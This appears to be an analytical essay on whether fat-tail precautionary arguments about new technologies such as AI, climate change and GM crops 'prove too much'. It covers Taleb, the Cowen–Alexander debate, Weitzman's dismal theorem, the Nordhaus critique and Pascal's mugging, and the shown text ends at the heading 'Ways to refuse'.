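# Do fat-tail arguments prove too much? Unknown extremes, new technologies and AI

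## What is a fat-tail argument, and what would it mean for one to prove too much?

A fat-tail argument is an argument for treating a new technology with strong precaution because past data cannot rule out an extreme loss. The technology may have done little or no harm so far, but the worry is that this record is a poor guide to the worst harm possible, and that better data may arrive too late to use. Writers have argued this way about genetically modified crops, the climate and, more recently, artificial intelligence.

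The usual objection is that if a missing track record and an imaginable disaster are enough to justify strong precautions, people should have taken them against nearly everything they ever invented. Particle colliders, synthetic chemicals and new crops all lacked a record when they were new, and someone could have imagined a disaster for each. Philosophers say that an argument with this fault "proves too much". Whether the objection is right depends on what the argument claims, which takes a little statistics to explain.

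### Thin tails and fat tails

The tail of a probability distribution is the part that covers its extreme outcomes. In a thin tail, extremes become rarer at least as fast as exponentially: every extra unit of loss cuts the remaining chance by at least some fixed fraction. In a fat tail, extremes become rarer more slowly than that. (Some authors write "heavy tail" and mean the same thing.)

*The Precautionary Principle* (Taleb, Read, Douady and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the difference with weight and wealth. Nobody weighs as much as ten average adults, so the heaviest person in a large crowd makes almost no difference to its total weight. But one person can own more than the poorest two billion people together, so a single person may account for most of the crowd's total wealth.

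The most common fat tail is the power law, in which the chance of a loss greater than *x* falls as *x* to the power of minus *a*. The number *a* is called the tail exponent, and a smaller exponent means a fatter tail.

Suppose one kind of loss follows a power law with an exponent of 1.5, so the chance of exceeding *x* is *x*^(−1.5) for any *x* above 1. For another kind, which follows an exponential distribution, that chance is e^(−0.345*x*). The constant 0.345 makes the two chances equal at a loss of 10 units.

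| Chance of a loss greater than | Power law, exponent 1.5 | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10^15 |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 10^150 |

A loss above 10 units is equally likely under the power law and the exponential, but a loss above 100 is a trillion times more likely under the power law. Losses above 100 also average 300 under the power law, compared with about 103 under the exponential.

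Suppose an insurer has records of a hundred past losses, all from one of these distributions. In either case, about three of them will exceed 10. Even under the power law, there is a 90% chance that none exceeds 100. So an insurer who looks only at the largest losses could well mistake the dangerous distribution for the harmless one, and further records without a very large loss would do little to correct the mistake.

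Taleb and colleagues go further for what they call ruin, a loss from which the system cannot recover, such as extinction. We cannot collect a series of observations of our own species going extinct, and evidence that comes only with the harm comes too late. They therefore hold that an approach based on counting past events cannot work for ruin at all. That seems right, but it is harder to say what one may conclude from it.

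### The argument and its reach

In its simplest form the fat-tail argument runs:

1. The technology is new, so no record constrains its worst outcomes.
2. Those outcomes could be near total.
3. Therefore strong precaution is due.

To get from its premises to its conclusion, the argument needs an unstated principle that strong precaution is due whenever the harm could be near total and no past record constrains the possible outcomes. Most of the trouble comes from this principle, because almost anything new seems to meet both conditions.

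Nobody has eaten a new shape of pasta before, so there is no record of its effects. Whether its worst outcome could be near total depends on what "could" means. If it means only that nothing anybody knows strictly rules the outcome out, one can still insist that it could. An argument that draws a practical conclusion from possibility in this thin sense is a mere possibility argument, and it works as well against pasta as against AI. If "could" means that there is some positive reason to expect such an outcome, the argument no longer applies to pasta. But then the premise that a technology could have such an outcome needs separate support, which the technology's newness doesn't provide.

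Whether something lacks a track record also depends on how broadly we describe it. Everything new lacks one under a narrow enough description and has a long one under a broad enough description. A particular plate of pasta has never existed before, for example, but people have eaten pasta for centuries. A missing record also doesn't show that a tail is fat. Without data, the tail could be thin or fat, and anyone who assumes it is fat needs some other reason to think so.

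Published versions of the argument differ in how strong their conclusions are. Taleb and colleagues defend a strong conclusion for a narrow class of cases. They argue that if an action is suspected of risking severe harm to the public at large, nobody should take it without near-certainty that it is safe, and the burden of proof lies with whoever proposes it. The philosopher Richard Chappell asks for much less. His *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* (2026) claims that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is a matter of time, with at least a 1% chance of arriving within five years. Because "we can't be confident" that humanity would long survive it, he concludes that the risk warrants urgent investigation and precautionary measures. His earlier essay *X-Risk Agnosticism* suggests that some spending on global catastrophes is clearly worthwhile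 unless one can put the chance of disaster below something like one in a million.

Later, this report discusses two related arguments separately. The economist Martin Weitzman's dismal theorem holds that uncertainty about a distribution's spread can make the expected loss from catastrophe grow without limit. In Pascalian arguments, a tiny probability determines the decision only because the stakes are enormous.

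### How the charge of proving too much works

Objecting that an argument proves too much is an old way to refute it. In the eleventh century, Anselm argued that God, as the greatest conceivable being, must exist, because existing is greater than not existing. Gaunilo answered that the same steps would prove that a perfect island exists. There is no such island, so something is wrong with Anselm's argument, even if we can't yet say what.

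Scott Alexander's *Proving Too Much* (2013) distinguishes two meanings of the phrase, the fallacy of making such an argument and the technique of pointing it out. His example is the claim that nobody may be an atheist because nobody can disprove the existence of God. By that reasoning, nobody may disbelieve in Bigfoot either. Juthe's *Refutation by Parallel Argument* (2008) describes the general method, in which the critic builds a parallel argument whose flaw is obvious.

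Mizrahi (2013), in *On Proving Too Much*, distinguishes three conclusions a critic might draw from such a parallel: the original argument has a false premise, its form is invalid, or it gives some support to its conclusion without settling the matter. Any of these can apply to a fat-tail argument, depending on how it is stated and used. If the missing principle is included, the argument is valid, so if it also rules out pasta, one of its premises must be false, most likely the principle. If the principle is left out, the conclusion does not follow. Someone who offers the argument as one consideration among several need only admit that it is inconclusive.

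The refutation succeeds only if the premises hold in the absurd case and the conclusion is false there. Critics of fat-tail arguments tend to neglect both conditions. For instance, if nature already produces the collisions that a new collider would, then the collider has a track record and is not a parallel case. The conclusion is also absurd only if it is strong. It would be absurd to ban every new chemical, but not to have competent people spend a few weeks checking one before it goes into the water supply. A defender who wants only that much can accept it for both chemicals and AI. The charge of proving too much is therefore a far bigger problem for Taleb and colleagues than for Chappell, unless Taleb and colleagues can show that their restrictions hold up.

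A defender who faces the charge has three possible answers.

One response is to accept the wide conclusion. Gwern Branwen's *One Man's Modus Ponens* explains that a valid argument shows only that one cannot accept the premises and reject the conclusion, so someone who is surer that the premises are true than that the conclusion is false may accept both. Such a person could hold that humanity has been reckless with every new technology and has been lucky so far. Few people believe this, and it is hard to reconcile with ordinary life.

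Another answer is to add a premise that restricts the argument to serious cases. Taleb and colleagues confine their principle to systemic and irreversible harm, which excludes risks such as crossing the road. In the discussion under Chappell's 2026 essay, one commenter pointed out that far more scientists and professors believe in Hinduism than in the near-term arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people in every area). The stakes are also very large if Hinduism is true, so should it get a probability above 1%? Another commenter replied that supernatural claims conflict fairly directly with known science, while near-term general AI does not. Adding this premise rules out a lot, but it would still allow any number of physically possible catastrophes.

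The last answer is to drop the argument. Someone can do this without conceding that the technology is safe, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion and other arguments may do better. *Arguments that arguments prove too much often prove too much*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, points out another limit of the charge of proving too much. If the logic is sound, the fault lies in a premise, and critics would help more by identifying the false premise, which is most of the work in evaluating a fat-tail argument.

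### Cowen and Alexander on AI

The best-known exchange on this question took place in spring 2023, after the economist Tyler Cowen published *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (Cowen 2023). Cowen observes that nobody had much idea of what would follow when printing or fossil fuels were new. He argues that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of AI either, and that the right attitude is "radical agnosticism", on which every specific scenario is pretty unlikely. He considers extinction through AI a distant possibility, "just like every other future you might be trying to imagine".

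He also explains why clever people might believe in it regardless. Destruction is easier than creation, so it is easier to tell a story in which everything ends than one in which a complicated society muddles through. People who argue about the future from scratch become gloomier the longer they argue.

Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to reason that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He gives the example of astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. People would have no idea what it would do, but they wouldn't take that as a reason to relax.

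Alexander then looks for a better argument in Cowen's essay and suggests that Cowen may rely on a base rate. There have been about a hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture, and none has killed humanity. But one could equally count the dozen or so times that a more intelligent species succeeded an earlier human ancestor, and in Alexander's telling the successor wiped out the ancestor every time. The palaeontology is loose, but the point doesn't depend on it. As in the pasta example, the choice of comparison determines the answer, and Cowen gives no reason for his.

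Cowen may instead mean that extinction is only one of a hundred possible futures, so its chance is 1%. Anyone can lower that figure by inventing more futures, so it doesn't measure the risk. Or he may mean that a scenario without proof has a probability of zero. Alexander compares this to doctors saying early in 2020 that there was no evidence of human-to-human spread of the new coronavirus, when nobody had yet looked. His own estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction was 33%.

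Alexander is right that uncertainty does not imply safety. If Cowen is truly agnostic, he should be as unsure of the good outcomes as of the bad, and "distant possibility" is already an estimate that he needs to argue for. A LessWrong commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* points out that an engineer may be unable to predict what nuclear power will do to civilisation and still be able to say that a certain reactor design will melt down. Comparisons with the printing press have no bearing on a specific warning like that.

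But Alexander overreaches when he says that total uncertainty about a statement calls for a probability of 50%. Ignorance alone doesn't justify any particular probability, high or low. If we gave 50% each to "AI kills everyone", "AI makes everyone rich" and "AI comes to nothing much", the total would be 150%, though at most one of them can happen. The 50% rule repeats the mistake of counting scenarios and treating them as equally likely, but with two possibilities, true and false, instead of a hundred.

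He also passes over Cowen's actual reason for going ahead. Cowen imagines a critic asking whether he would board a plane with radical uncertainty about whether it could land. Cowen answers that staying on the ground is not an option, because the long calm that Americans have enjoyed is ending anyway, and that AI at least offers something in return. This is a claim about the alternatives, which "therefore it will be fine" summarizes poorly. One weakness of the claim is that slower or more careful development is also an alternative, though Cowen doubts that it is available. In a *Free Press* essay from the summer of 2026, he answers "Not much" when asked what could stop or significantly slow AI.

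Cowen is right that being able to imagine a disaster, even as a vivid and coherent story, is very little evidence that it will happen. Someone who goes from "nobody can rule it out" to "so we must act" has said nothing that distinguishes AI from other new technologies. Cowen still supports research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, and has funded some of it. His complaint, according to the summary he posted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), is that the worriers need to make a more convincing case and are too ready to give up freedom for the sake of a risk that is far from certain. More recently, Yglesias reports in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* (2026), Cowen has been challenging them to make predictions that people could invest on. Yglesias answers that people worried about AI safety mostly gave him bullish advice, along the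 lines of "buy Nvidia", and that it paid off. This is some evidence that they understood where the technology was going, but hardly any evidence about extinction, since no investor would be alive to profit from predicting it.

The starship example shows that "uncertain, therefore fine" proves too much. But it does not show that uncertainty alone is a reason for alarm. People would fear the ship because it is enormous, it is coming here, and whoever built it can evidently do things that we cannot. The new pasta has no track record either, and nobody fears it. A defender of the fat-tail argument therefore has to explain why the starship is alarming and the pasta is not, and there are three tests that might do this.

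The mechanism test requires a warning to describe a causal path to the harm, with support for each step. The fat-tail test requires evidence that the harm has a fat tail, and missing data doesn't count as such evidence. The self-propagation test requires that the hazard be able to spread without further human help, because a harm that stays where it began is much less likely to become total.

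## Does the dismal theorem demand unlimited spending on every imaginable catastrophe?

Missing data alone does not show that a tail is fat. But anyone who has to decide now needs a forecast, and that forecast has to allow for the forecaster's own ignorance. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed that under fairly ordinary assumptions this ignorance by itself can produce a tail fat enough to make the expected stakes infinite. This result, his dismal theorem, is the most rigorous version of the fat-tail argument, but it risks proving too much because people are ignorant about nearly everything new.

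### From an unknown spread to an infinite expectation

Weitzman's model has two periods, the present and a future roughly two centuries away. Consumption is 1 today and *C* in the future, after climate damage. Utility has constant relative risk aversion and equals *C*^(1−η)/(1−η), where η measures how strongly people dislike risk. If η is 2, which Weitzman suggests is plausible, utility is −1/*C* and marginal utility, the value of a little extra consumption, is 1/*C*². An extra dollar is then worth four times as much if people's consumption halves.

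In the model, the most people would give up today for one more certain unit of future consumption is the expected value of 1/*C*², multiplied by a discount factor for impatience. Weitzman uses this quantity as his general indicator of how much we should give up now because the future is uncertain.

The logarithm of consumption, *Y* = ln *C*, is easier to work with because 1/*C*² becomes e^(−2*Y*). Suppose *Y* follows a normal distribution with a known mean μ and a known standard deviation *s*. The expected value of e^(−2*Y*) is then e^(−2μ+2*s*²), which is finite. Marginal utility grows exponentially as *Y* falls, but the probabilities in a normal distribution shrink even faster.

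In practice nobody knows *s*, so we have to estimate it from *n* observations, which Weitzman likens to the findings of *n* scientific or economic studies. We also need a prior, a distribution for *s* before we look at the data. Weitzman uses one proportional to *s*^(−*k*), which favours no particular scale, and treats *k* as a rough measure of how much we know beforehand.

A forecast of *Y* then has to average over all the normal distributions that might be right, weighting each by how well it fits the data and the prior. Very large values of *s*, which make disaster likely, get little weight but never zero. The average is a Student-t distribution. It looks much like a normal distribution in the middle, but far out its density falls only as |*Y*| to the power of −(*n*+*k*).

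So the probability of a disaster falls polynomially with its size, while marginal utility rises exponentially. The table shows this for *n*+*k* = 11. The last column multiplies marginal utility by |*Y*|^(−11) to give, up to a constant factor, how much outcomes of that size add to the expectation.

| *Y* | Consumption left, as a share of today's | Marginal utility | Contribution to the expectation |
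|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.7% | 22,000 | 0.0005 |
| −10 | 0.005% | 490 million | 0.005 |
| −20 | 2 billionths | 2 × 10^17 | 1,150 |
| −30 | 1 ten-trillionth | 10^26 | 6 billion |

The contributions keep growing as *Y* falls below −5.5, so their total is infinite. This would be true with any finite amount of data. If *n*+*k* were 100, for example, the contributions would start growing at *Y* = −50 instead, and the total would still be infinite.

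The general theorem depends on the same race. The underlying distribution need not be normal, and it can even have a strict worst case for each value of *s*, because *s* has no upper limit. The utility function only has to keep some positive relative risk aversion as consumption approaches zero.

The table also shows that the infinity comes from levels of consumption too low for anyone to survive. If the average person consumes $10,000 a year now, *Y* = −20 leaves each person about two thousandths of a cent, and nobody would be alive to value the extra dollar. Weitzman therefore sets a minimum level of consumption, below which everyone counts as dead, and derives it from something like the value of a statistical life. If people want $1,000 to accept an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, economists put the value of a statistical life at $10 million. His number λ is the equivalent for a whole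 society, the rate at which it would trade consumption against the risk of its own end. He describes it as something like the value of "statistical civilization as we know it".

For individuals, Weitzman puts the value of a statistical life at very roughly 100 times annual consumption. He thinks λ should be much higher for civilisation, and tries 1,000. With risk aversion of 2, the floor on consumption is 1/(1+λ) of today's level, so a λ of 1,000 puts it at about a thousandth. Strictly speaking, the dismal theorem is about this capped model, in which the expectation is finite for any finite λ but grows without limit as λ grows.

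### Nordhaus's objections

William Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, accepted that Weitzman had made an important point about choosing probability distributions, but argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. He also thought it would apply to far too many imaginable catastrophes. *Decision theory and the doom scenario of climate catastrophe* (2016) reproduces a passage in which he lists some of them, including rogue weeds, alien invaders and "enslavement by advanced robots". He wrote that if we accepted the theorem for all of them, we would probably "dissolve in a sea of anxiety".

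Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, imagines a killer asteroid that has a very tiny probability of hitting the Earth and that we could deflect for $10 trillion. With Weitzman's utility function and no floor, zero consumption is infinitely bad, so society should pay the $10 trillion whether the probability is 10^(−10), 10^(−20) or 10^(−1,000,000). This is the economic version of the charge that fat-tail arguments prove too much, since the same calculation would apply to any new product, however harmless it seems, if someone gave it a nonzero probability of ending the world.

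Nordhaus also has several technical complaints, and they are not equally good.

Nordhaus points out that a fat tail is not enough to produce the infinity. If 1/*C* follows a power law, the expected value of 1/*C*² is finite whenever the tail exponent is above 2. More generally, with risk aversion η, the expected value of 1/*C*^η is finite whenever the exponent is above η. An infinite answer therefore requires a very fat tail or very risk-averse people. Weitzman gets an infinite answer because the power law in his model applies to the logarithm of consumption, which makes the tail for consumption itself fatter than any ordinary power law. That is a strong assumption, and Nordhaus's data on collapses in national output since 1950 do not support a tail that fat.

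Weitzman concedes part of this in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2011), where he grants that a fat-tailed distribution of temperatures has little effect unless very high temperatures also do very great damage. In the standard economic model of the time, 10°C of warming cost 19% of world output. Over two centuries, that loss is equivalent to growing at 1.9% a year instead of 2%. With damages so mild, almost any distribution of temperatures looks harmless. Weitzman found the 19% figure unbelievably low, and it is hard to disagree, but his objection to the damage estimate does not depend on the theorem. Anthoff and Tol (2021) later tested the theorem empirically. Two of their three models did not support it, the third did at low discount rates, and their meta-analysis could not reject it.

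Another complaint is that sensible bounds remove the infinity. Nordhaus uses ice-core records to argue that doubling greenhouse gases could not warm the planet by more than about 12°C. Weitzman had already considered such a ceiling. He argued that even if physics limits the temperature, nobody knows how much welfare would be lost near the limit, so the loss remains unbounded for practical purposes.

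The criticism that utility should be bounded is harder to dismiss. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, reviews the criticisms of the theorem and considers this one the most robust. He proposes a wider family of utility functions, those with harmonic absolute risk aversion. A simple member of the family replaces *C* with *C*+*b*, where *b* is a small constant. Marginal utility at zero consumption is then 1/*b*² instead of infinity, so the expectation is finite however fat the tail. Millner finds that, for a plausible range of parameters, policy no longer depends much on the tail.

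Someone still has to choose the function, which means deciding how bad a total catastrophe would be. Millner treats this as an ethical and empirical question and shows that asking people doesn't straightforwardly answer it. Even if each person's utility is bounded, a social welfare function that combines them may not be, because a few extremely risk-averse people can dominate the total. He adds that both sides of the debate implicitly judge outcomes by average utility, an awkward measure for catastrophes that change how many people exist.

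Nordhaus's remaining complaint is that the theorem contains no policy. It gives the price of one small, certain addition to future consumption, and an infinite price for the first unit does not mean that society should hand over everything. Millner explains that if people today can transfer an amount *a* to the future with certainty, future people will have at least *a*, so their marginal utility can't exceed 1/*a*². His equations imply that the best transfer is never more than half of today's consumption, no matter how fat the tail is.

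This reply assumes that there is somewhere safe to put the consumption, and in a real catastrophe there may not be. So Millner also considers spending that changes the odds. In his climate example, the probability density of a temperature rise *T* falls as *T*^(−*g*) and consumption falls as *T*^(−γ). The expected loss is finite only if *g* is greater than 1+γ(η−1), where η is risk aversion. If γ is 2, as in Nordhaus's own model, and η is also 2, then *g* has to exceed 3. One theoretical distribution for the climate's response has a *g* of only 2. If no affordable policy raises *g* above 3, the expected loss is infinite whatever anyone spends, and the usual comparison of costs and benefits breaks down. The theorem can therefore be extended to policy, but the result is mostly a breakdown of the method, which is a poor argument for any particular budget.

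### The asteroid with a cap

Weitzman replied in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (Weitzman 2009) that the infinity is easy to remove but that removing it solves very little. Economists can truncate the distribution, bound the utility function or add a value of statistical life, but the finite number they get depends heavily on the limit they choose.

His capped model is simple enough to check this. With risk aversion of 2, utility is (1+λ) − 1/*C*. Today's consumption has a utility of λ, and death has a utility of zero. Let *q* be the probability of a catastrophe that kills everyone within the period, and let *w* be the largest share of consumption that society would pay to remove it. At that price, paying and taking the risk are equally good:

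(1+λ) − 1/(1−*w*) = (1−*q*)λ

Solving this gives *w* = λ*q*/(1+λ*q*). Weitzman reports only the 83% share for λ = 1,000 and *q* = 0.005. The other results follow from his equations.

| Probability of catastrophe | λ = 100 | λ = 1,000 | λ = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 33% | 83% | 99.98% |
| 10^(−6) | 0.01% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 10^(−10) | 0.000001% | 0.00001% | 0.01% |

If world consumption is roughly $100 trillion a year, λ = 1,000 and the probability of impact is 10^(−10), society should pay up to $10 million to deflect Nordhaus's asteroid. His price of $10 trillion is a million times that limit. Deflection at that price is worthwhile only if the chance of impact is at least about 1 in 9,000. If the probability is 10^(−20), society should pay no more than a tenth of a cent.

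So the objection succeeds only against the uncapped model. Once λ is fixed, the amount worth paying to prevent a catastrophe shrinks in proportion to its probability, so far-fetched catastrophes justify very little spending. Nordhaus suggested treating near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad, which puts him closer to Weitzman on this point than the tone of their exchange suggests.

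But the table also supports Weitzman's warning. Raising λ from 1,000 to a million raises the price of the asteroid risk from $10 million to $10 billion, and the price of a one-in-a-million risk from 0.1% of consumption to half of it. The payment depends on the product of λ and *q*, so it approaches zero if *q* keeps falling while λ is fixed, and approaches all of consumption if λ keeps rising while *q* is fixed. The theorem sets no limit on λ, so someone who thinks the loss of civilisation is unimaginably bad can justify almost any sacrifice to avoid almost any risk.

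The 83% may already be too much. It means that people should be willing to live on a sixth of what they now consume to eliminate a 1-in-200 chance of disaster. This could show how much civilisation is worth, or it could show that 1,000 is too high. Weitzman thinks that such a number, when applied to the worst imaginable climate catastrophe, can at best be right to within about a factor of ten.

The calculation so far has taken *q* as given, but the theorem is about situations in which nobody knows it. In Weitzman's model a higher λ also lowers the floor, which makes falling through it less likely, by an amount that depends on the tail. Suppose log consumption centres on today's level and follows a Student-t distribution with a scale of one unit and *n*+*k* = 11, as in the earlier table. Counting only the chance of falling through the floor, the share worth paying is about 2% when λ is 1,000,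 4% at a million, 43% at a billion and 98% at a trillion. Under a normal distribution with the same scale, it is a few billionths when λ is 1,000 and shrinks as λ rises. The dismal theorem's effect appears even in the capped model because, with the fat tail, the stakes grow faster than the probability shrinks.

The trillion should make us suspicious, however, because it puts the floor at a trillionth of today's consumption, and people would starve long before that. The model uses the same number to set both how bad the end of civilisation would be and how far consumption has to fall before civilisation ends. There is no good reason to tie these together, because the level at which people starve doesn't depend on how much anyone values civilisation. If we fix the floor at that level, *q* no longer changes with λ, and the shape of the tail matters only through its effect on *q*. Choosing λ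 remains as difficult as before, but it is now mainly a question about values rather than statistics.

A cap also means that a fat tail isn't always worse than a thin one. Weitzman's 2011 article compares the two when greenhouse gases stabilise at 700 parts per million. The chance of at least 10°C of warming is 3.2% with his fat-tailed distribution and 0.1% with the thin-tailed one. But the chance of at least 5°C is 25% with the fat tail and 29% with the thin one. If 5°C were already about as bad as things could get, the thin tail would justify more spending.

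### Telling one catastrophe from another

Weitzman accuses Nordhaus of arguing by "guilt by association". The theorem might also apply to asteroids, but that is no reason to exempt the climate from it. Weitzman also doesn't accept that the list of candidates is endless. He counts about half a dozen serious rivals to climate change: biotechnology, nanotechnology, asteroids, strangelets (hypothetical particles that some people feared a collider might create), pandemics, nuclear proliferation and "runaway computer systems". Each may deserve its own rough estimate of probabilities and costs.

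Something other than the theorem must be keeping this list short, because every new thing comes with an unknown spread of outcomes, and one can always decline to put a bound on its damage. Weitzman's 2009 article gives his explanation for two cases, genetically modified crops and asteroids, in terms of the numbers *k* and *n*.

With the crops, he appeals to prior knowledge, a high *k*. He argues that engineered genes are unlikely to escape and wreck wild ecosystems. Endless combinations of genes have arisen in nature over millions of years, and only the fittest have survived, so a plant with traits that suit farmers is unlikely to outcompete wild plants. Breeders can also insert genes that stop the crop from reproducing.

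With asteroids he appeals to data, a high *n*. Astronomers know a good deal about asteroid orbits and about how often large asteroids have struck in the past. An impact of the size that happens once in a hundred million years has a chance of about two in a million over two centuries. Weitzman puts the chance of a climate cataclysm, with more than 20°C of warming, at about 1%, and calls this roughly 10,000 times larger. (Dividing the two figures gives 5,000, but nothing depends on a factor of two.)

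He thinks both numbers are low for the climate. Carbon dioxide stayed below 300 parts per million for 800,000 years but had passed 390 by the time of his 2011 article. Averaging 22 published studies, he estimated a probability of about 5% that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by more than 7°C. He then added further feedbacks, such as methane from thawing permafrost, and arrived at 5% for more than 10°C and 1% for more than 20°C, figures he calls "wildly uncertain". Nordhaus objects in his 2010 draft that one can't get the extreme percentiles of a combined distribution by averaging the extreme percentiles of separate studies. If the studies are even partly independent, averaging them this way makes the tail look too fat.

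This is a reasonable way to tell catastrophes apart, but the uncapped theorem doesn't support it. Without a cap, the expectation is infinite for every finite *n*+*k*, so a higher value for asteroids doesn't distinguish them from the climate. Knowledge makes a difference only when there is a cap. In the example with λ = 1,000, raising *n*+*k* from 11 to 31 cuts the share worth paying from about 2% to about 0.006%. Weitzman therefore needs the cap to answer Nordhaus, and with the cap in place, the result depends on the evidence about each hazard. His case for worrying about the climate rests on the ice cores, the permafrost and the 22 studies. He admits that his ranking may be "little more than raw intuition".

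Weitzman's particular judgements are also open to dispute. Taleb and colleagues treat genetically modified crops as a leading case for their precautionary principle, while he considers them one of the easier cases to set aside. He does not say where runaway computer systems belong. They seem to have a low *n*, since no such catastrophe has occurred, but he does not discuss whether prior knowledge makes one implausible, as he thinks it does for the crops.

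Weitzman also argues that if a policymaker gives a 50% chance to his fat-tailed model and a 50% chance to a critic's thin-tailed one, policy should lean towards his side, because the consequences of being wrong are so unequal. This argument is better than it looks. If one expert told you that your house needs full fire insurance and another told you that it needs none, you would lean towards insuring it rather than choose at random.

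That is right in ordinary cases, and it is another reason the cap is necessary. Half of an infinite loss is infinite, and so is a billionth of one, so without a cap the policymaker would have to follow Weitzman's model even if she gave it only a one-in-a-billion chance of being correct. A cap lets the critic's doubts affect the decision. Giving the fat-tailed model a 50% chance then halves the probability of catastrophe that it contributes, and giving it a one-in-a-billion chance makes that contribution negligible.

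By 2011, Nordhaus and Weitzman held similar views on method. In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2011) concludes that no universal rule determines when analysts should apply cost-benefit analysis. Weitzman had already written that the relevance of his theorem must be decided case by case. Neither thinks the theorem can determine how much society should spend.

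### Several catastrophes at once

Even the capped formula gives misleading results if one applies it to each catastrophe separately. With λ = 1,000, removing a catastrophe with a probability of 0.005 is worth 83% of consumption. Adding the separate values for two such catastrophes would make removing both appear to be worth 167% of consumption. Considered together, they have a combined probability of about 0.01, and removing both is worth 91%. Once society has paid 83% to remove one, it is so much poorer that removing the other is worth only about 8% of its original consumption.

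Now suppose that preventing each catastrophe costs half of consumption. Either project easily passes a cost-benefit test by itself, but doing both would leave people with nothing to live on. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck study the general problem in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) and conclude that society should not necessarily avert every catastrophe, even when the benefit of averting each one exceeds its cost. Assessing the threats one at a time can lead to policies that are far from the best available.

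This makes Weitzman's complaint about guilt by association less convincing. He is right that other threats don't make climate change safe, but how much to spend on it depends on what else society has to pay for, including protection against the other threats on Nordhaus's list.

For very small risks the interaction nearly disappears and the prices can be added up, so a long enough list of imagined catastrophes could seem to justify enormous spending. A million catastrophes, each with a probability of 10^(−10), have a combined probability of 1 in 10,000, and removing them all would be worth about 9% of consumption, or $9 trillion a year. But nobody measured those probabilities. Thinking up another million stories doesn't make the world twice as dangerous, and without some evidence for the new stories, the same total probability has to be divided among all of them.

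## How does a fat tail differ from a tiny probability of an enormous loss?

Imagining more disasters doesn't make the world more dangerous, but someone can still describe a single outcome with stakes so large that even a tiny probability of it decides what we should do. Such Pascalian arguments are easy to confuse with fat-tail arguments because both are about rare and terrible events.

### The mugger

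In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a stranger who threatens to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people unless he is given five dollars. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high, and 3^^^^3 is vastly larger still.

The stranger is almost certainly lying. Yudkowsky's worry was about Solomonoff induction, a formal method that gives a hypothesis a lower probability if the shortest computer program describing it is longer. Because 3^^^^3 takes only a few symbols to write, the stranger can make the stake vastly larger while lowering the probability only slightly. An AI system that maximised expected value using these probabilities would let such threats override everything else.

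*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turned the story into a dialogue with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day to Pascal. Pascal puts the chance that the man has magic powers and will keep his promises at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days, an expected gain of 100 days against the loss of one. Pascal values every day equally and doesn't believe in risk aversion, so he hands over the wallet.

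Earlier in the dialogue, Pascal is more careful, giving the mugger a 1-in-1,000 chance of coming back with ten times the money but a much lower chance of coming back with 2,000 times as much. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, notes that the mugger doesn't object to this reasoning. If every tenfold increase in the promise cuts the probability Pascal assigns to it by more than a factor of ten, larger promises make the offer worse. So the trick works only if the probability falls more slowly than the stake rises. For a power law, the tail exponent measures how fast the probability falls as the stake rises.

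### Where the expected loss comes from

Suppose the number of deaths in some kind of disaster follows a power law with tail exponent *a* and a minimum of one death. We can group the possible disasters by size into 1 to 10 deaths, 10 to 100 deaths, and so on. Losses in each group are ten times larger than in the one before and 10^*a* times less likely, so the group's contribution to the expected number of deaths is 10^(1−*a*) times the previous group's.

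| Deaths | Exponent 1.5 | Exponent 1 | Exponent 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| 10 to 100 | 0.65 | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 0.21 | 2.3 | 22 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 0.065 | 2.3 | 68 |
| 1 billion to 10 billion | 0.00006 | 2.3 | 68,000 |

When the exponent is 1.5, each step adds about 3.2 times less than the one before. The total is three deaths, and 90% of it comes from disasters that kill fewer than 100 people. Someone who had never considered disasters that kill more than a million people would underestimate the total by only 0.1%. When the exponent is 1, every step adds the same amount, and when it is 0.5, each step adds about 3.2 times more. The most extreme outcomes determine the total only when the exponent is 1 or below.

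Yudkowsky's mugger is a more extreme case than any of these, because the stake he names can grow enormously while its probability barely falls. That amounts to an exponent of nearly zero. The exponent comes from a rule that bases probability on the length of a description, not from data on muggers.

The table also allows for more deaths than there are people. If we count every outcome above 8 billion deaths as the death of everyone, all three totals are finite.

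| | Exponent 1.5 | Exponent 1 | Exponent 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that everyone dies | 1 in 700 trillion | 1 in 8 billion | 1 in 89,000 |
| Expected deaths | 3 | 24 | 179,000 |
| Share of expected deaths due to extinction | 0.0004% | 4% | 50% |

Some philosophers would also count the people who would never be born, potentially trillions of them. With an exponent of 1, extinction matters as much as all smaller disasters together if it is equivalent to losing about 180 billion lives, so counting trillions would easily make it matter more. With an exponent of 1.5, the threshold is about 2 quadrillion lives. The cap also doesn't limit the loss threatened by Yudkowsky's mugger, whose victims live outside our world.

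A fat tail is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for an argument to be Pascalian. Bostrom's mugger offers a single prize with a single probability, so there is no tail to measure.

### Ways to refuse

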